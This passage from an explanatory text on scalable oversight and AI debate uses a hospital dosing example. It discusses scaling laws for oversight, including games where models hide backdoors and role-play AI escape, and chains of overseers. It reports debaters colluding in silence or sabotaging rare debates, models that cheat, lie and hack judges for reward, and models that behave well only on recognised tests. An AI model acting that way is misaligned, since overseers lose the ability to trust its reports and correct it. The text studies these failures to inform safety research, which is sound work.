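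A count like this replaces an explanation with a track record. It requires patients who have already received the treatment and been followed for long enough. A new combination of drugs has no such patients, so the doctor can rely only on the critic's record on other questions.

### When the gap in ability grows too wide

Even a fault with a clear explanation may be out of reach if the judge is too weak to follow it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how oversight changes with the gap between an overseer and the system it oversees. The researchers had language models play four games in both roles. They rated each model's skill in each role with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

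1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared skill at each game with general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill to follow a line with three parts. Below some level of general ability *g*₁ a model can't play the game, so its rating stays flat at *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂ its rating rises in a straight line:

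*E* = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁).

Above *g*₂ the line is flat again, because a perfect player can't improve. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, the models' results roughly followed this shape. In the four oversight games, the important question was whose line was steeper.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
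| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly working against them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. The scores in the other games are far lower, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those games. On most of the question sets, more capable debaters did not fool judges more often, so a judge who is already far behind may not do much worse as the debaters improve.

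In the code results, more capable models succeeded more often because more of their hidden faults worked. When a fault worked, a stronger model was no better at concealing it from the overseer. Greater capability might help more if a model were trained specifically to conceal faults.

The percentages are rough. The researchers told models to deceive rather than training them to, and Chatbot Arena votes measure what people like as well as how capable a model is. The estimates also rely on straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier. The percentages are more useful for comparing the games than for forecasting what would happen with any real system.

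#### Chains of overseers

One way to handle a wide gap is to oversee in steps, where a trusted weak system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The success rates in the table are already based on the best number of steps for each game.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* derives when more steps help. In the simplest case, overseer and opponent gain equally from general ability. Let *D* be the whole gap in general ability, *n* the number of steps, and *A* the overseer's lead in the game when both sides are equally capable. Each step covers a gap of *D*/*n*, and all the steps have to succeed, so the chance of success is

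(1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)))^*n*.

The table works this out for a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Overseer leads by 400 points at equal ability | Neither side leads at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps when the game favours the overseer, until the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit. Every added step lowers the chance of success if the game favours neither side. Even the best chain in the table fails two times in three. If the overseer's lead were 800 points, the best chain would succeed about 88% of the time, so making the task easier for the overseer matters more than adding steps.

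Developers would also have to do this repeatedly. If each chain has an 88% chance of success and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control drops below half at the sixth chain. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but in practice a faulty system that escaped detection early on might deliberately approve a faulty successor, or a later overseer might catch what an earlier one missed.

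In a chain of oversight, the person can follow the first step, but later verdicts come from AI systems that she trusts because earlier systems approved them. The hospital might end up with a sound decision about its dosing rule that no doctor there could explain.

### Two debaters with the same blind spot or the same aim

Debate works only if the opponent detects the fault and will point it out. An opponent that is a copy of the system it is debating may miss the fault because both have the same blind spots.

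The hospital can measure how far two debaters' blind spots overlap by planting 200 faults and counting how many both miss. If each debater misses 20 and their misses are independent, that count will be about 2. If it is 18, the debaters share almost all their blind spots.

The zero-sum reward partly addresses this problem. A debater that learned to see what its opponent misses would win more often, so training pushes each side to look harder. But a reward can only reinforce an objection that a debater sometimes makes, so if no copy ever mentions the filter in the dosing case, training can't reinforce that objection.

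Two debaters might also both see the fault and want the judge to miss it. The zero-sum reward is a stronger safeguard in this case. Suppose a debater earns 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and each wins half the time if both keep quiet about the fault. Silence then earns each of them 0 on average, while exposing the fault earns 1, so debaters that care only about the reward can't keep an agreement to stay silent. Silence would last only if each debater valued approval of the harmful action at more than 1, on the same scale as the reward.

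Training should weaken that preference, since a debater loses reward whenever it acts on it. However, if a debater deliberately lost only one debate in 10,000, its average reward would fall so little that training would hardly correct it. That one debate could be enough to cause serious harm if it concerned a high-stakes decision, which is another reason the case for debate is stronger in low-stakes settings.

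The debaters would also need to agree to stay silent about a fault without discussing it, because a person or another AI system can read what they say to each other. Copies of one model might manage this if each could predict what the other would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align highly capable AI, argued in 2022 that setting AI systems against each other would stop working once they could reason about each other well enough to coordinate. Nobody knows how capable they would have to be to do this. Developers can test for such silence by choosing a fault that each of two debaters reports when questioned alone, then checking whether either raises it in a debate. However, a system that recognises the test could report the fault there and still stay silent in other debates.

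### Yudkowsky, Irving and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened with superalignment, which means getting systems far more capable than people to act as people intend. He said he expects it to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

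Yudkowsky's pessimism rests partly on the limits described above. He argued in 2022 that people can't check the plans of a system much more capable than they are, and that it may understand consequences its overseers can't see. If he is right, better rules for debate would not help, because a judge who can't tell a good plan from a bad one gives the debaters no reason to prefer the good one. His argument is strongest for plans whose effects depend on knowledge people lack, and weaker where one checkable detail is enough to refute a plan, as with the excluded patients.

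Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, treat the remaining difficulties as research problems in their safety case sketch. UK AISI used the gaps in the sketch as a research agenda.

Irving has since become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that combines automated alignment research with theory. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution raised $160 million within its first couple of months and argues that the work requires a large organisation with a lot of computing power. Founding it was partly a bet against Yudkowsky's view of institutions. Later work on obfuscated arguments gives Irving some support, because researchers found protocols that handle part of a problem that was unsolved in 2020. But those protocols work only when the conclusion can survive small errors, and nobody has supplied the sketch's exploration guarantee, the evidence that a model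 isn't holding back better strategies.

Christiano's position in November 2026 was between the two. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders, the systems that score a model's work during training, will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow.

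In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Rob Wiblin says that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Better oversight makes scores more accurate, but a model that seeks high scores still has a reason to look for whatever the oversight misses. This is the judge hacking seen in training with debate, except that the model may also recognise what it is doing.

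In Patel's summary, the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. Resolution's plan also relies on automated research. Both depend on people telling good alignment research from bad, which is one of the hardest tasks for debate and recursive oversight. All three men could accept that debate helps with present systems. They disagree about whether anyone can close its gaps before systems become too capable for debate to help, and no experiment so far comes close to settling that.

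### Signs that the limit is near

A hospital can notice when its procedure stops helping, even though it can't measure how much more capable its agent is than its doctors. To do this, it needs cases with known answers, including new ones whose outcomes have only recently become clear. It should mix these with ordinary cases so that neither the doctors nor the AI systems can tell them apart.

The earliest sign that explanation is no longer working may be a critic that recognises wrong answers no better than the judge does. The hospital should look at the cases where the critic and the unaided doctor disagree. Suppose that over 200 cases the critic was right and the doctor wrong on 30, and the reverse happened on 14. The critic can then help the doctor, and a lead that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. If the numbers move towards 20 and 20 as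 the agent takes on harder work, the critic is losing its advantage over the doctor. The hospital should also check how often both are wrong, because equal accuracy is no concern if both rarely make mistakes.

Another sign is that judges stop checking. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* notes that very large or complicated outputs might quickly exceed what people, or a less capable AI system they trust, can verify. The hospital can record how often doctors open the files a critic refers to, and insert some false objections. If doctors uphold 95% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones, they are probably checking. If they uphold 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, they are mostly repeating the critic. This will happen both when doctors are overloaded and when they can't understand the objection. Giving some doctors half as many cases should show which explanation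 is right.

Verdicts may also drift away from known answers while everything else looks normal. During training, the reward can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the agent's approval rate. Suppose doctors with AI help normally judge 90% of known cases correctly, and the hospital includes 30 such cases each month. An alarm set at seven or more errors would go off in about 3% of months if accuracy hadn't changed. If accuracy fell to 75%, it would go off in about 65% of months, and the chance of at least one alarm in two months would be about 88%. A smaller fall would take much longer to detect, and harm from a rare kind of case might never appear in the sample.

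The most direct sign that explanation has stopped working is that people can't settle the leaf claims. The hospital can give the same leaf claims to two doctors separately, once with ten minutes and once with two hours. If their agreement rises from 70% to 92%, they needed more time. If it rises only to 72%, either the claims need splitting further or people can't settle them. Splitting them repeatedly should show which is true. If the new subclaims are as contested as the old ones, splitting isn't resolving the disagreement. Because doctors can also agree on a wrong answer, some of these claims should have known answers.

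None of these measurements detects a fault that every person and every available AI system misses. An agent could also behave well on any case it recognises as a test. The hospital can learn from the signs that it has reached a limit, but it could still be near one when it sees no signs.

### What the overseer can do then

A judge doesn't have to choose a winner. Anthropic's 2023 framework allowed a debate to end undecided when neither side had presented a complete and convincing argument. Anthropic intended this to lessen the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the judge would no longer have to rule on a case that neither side could make clear. The doctor can likewise record that she doesn't know, which is more useful to the hospital than a guess that could be mistaken for a conclusion.

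She can then ask for a different proposal. The agent might find a slightly less effective dosing rule that depends on age, weight and two blood tests, with reasons she can check. The hospital gives up some benefit in return for a rule its staff can oversee. If the original rule was predicted to prevent 50 hospital admissions a year and the simpler one prevents 40, choosing the simpler rule means ten more admissions a year. That assumes the prediction was correct, which nobody at the hospital could confirm.

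If the consequences appear soon enough, the hospital can run a small trial, order an independent kidney test or check another hospital's records to answer a question that no argument would settle. It can also use a more reversible version of the action, such as a lower dose that doctors can change at any time.

If none of this is possible, the hospital has to decide without understanding. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is good, *B* the benefit if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Accepting is worthwhile only if

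*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If a bad rule does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, *p* has to exceed about 95%. Suppose 90% of the agent's recommendations have been good. While debate still works, the doctor's approval might raise *p* to 98%, and the hospital could accept. Once her verdicts no longer depend on whether the rule is good, *p* stays at 90% whatever she says, and the hospital should refuse. If a bad rule did only five times as much harm, the threshold would be 83%, and accepting the agent's advice without an explanation could be reasonable.

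The 90% figure needs as much care as the verdict, because it comes from past recommendations whose results the hospital could assess, and recommendations nobody can explain may be worse. A system that searches for plans that look good will sometimes find one that looks excellent because the measurement is faulty. The hospital therefore has reason to use a lower figure for proposals its doctors can't follow, which makes refusal the right choice more often.

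Refusing plans they can't understand protects people only if others refuse too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu note that people could avoid the whole problem by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans for their predicted results. But they worry that such systems may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them and might lead to their use despite the risks. A hospital that turns down a plan it can't understand may lose patients to another hospital that accepts it, whose results could look better for several years.
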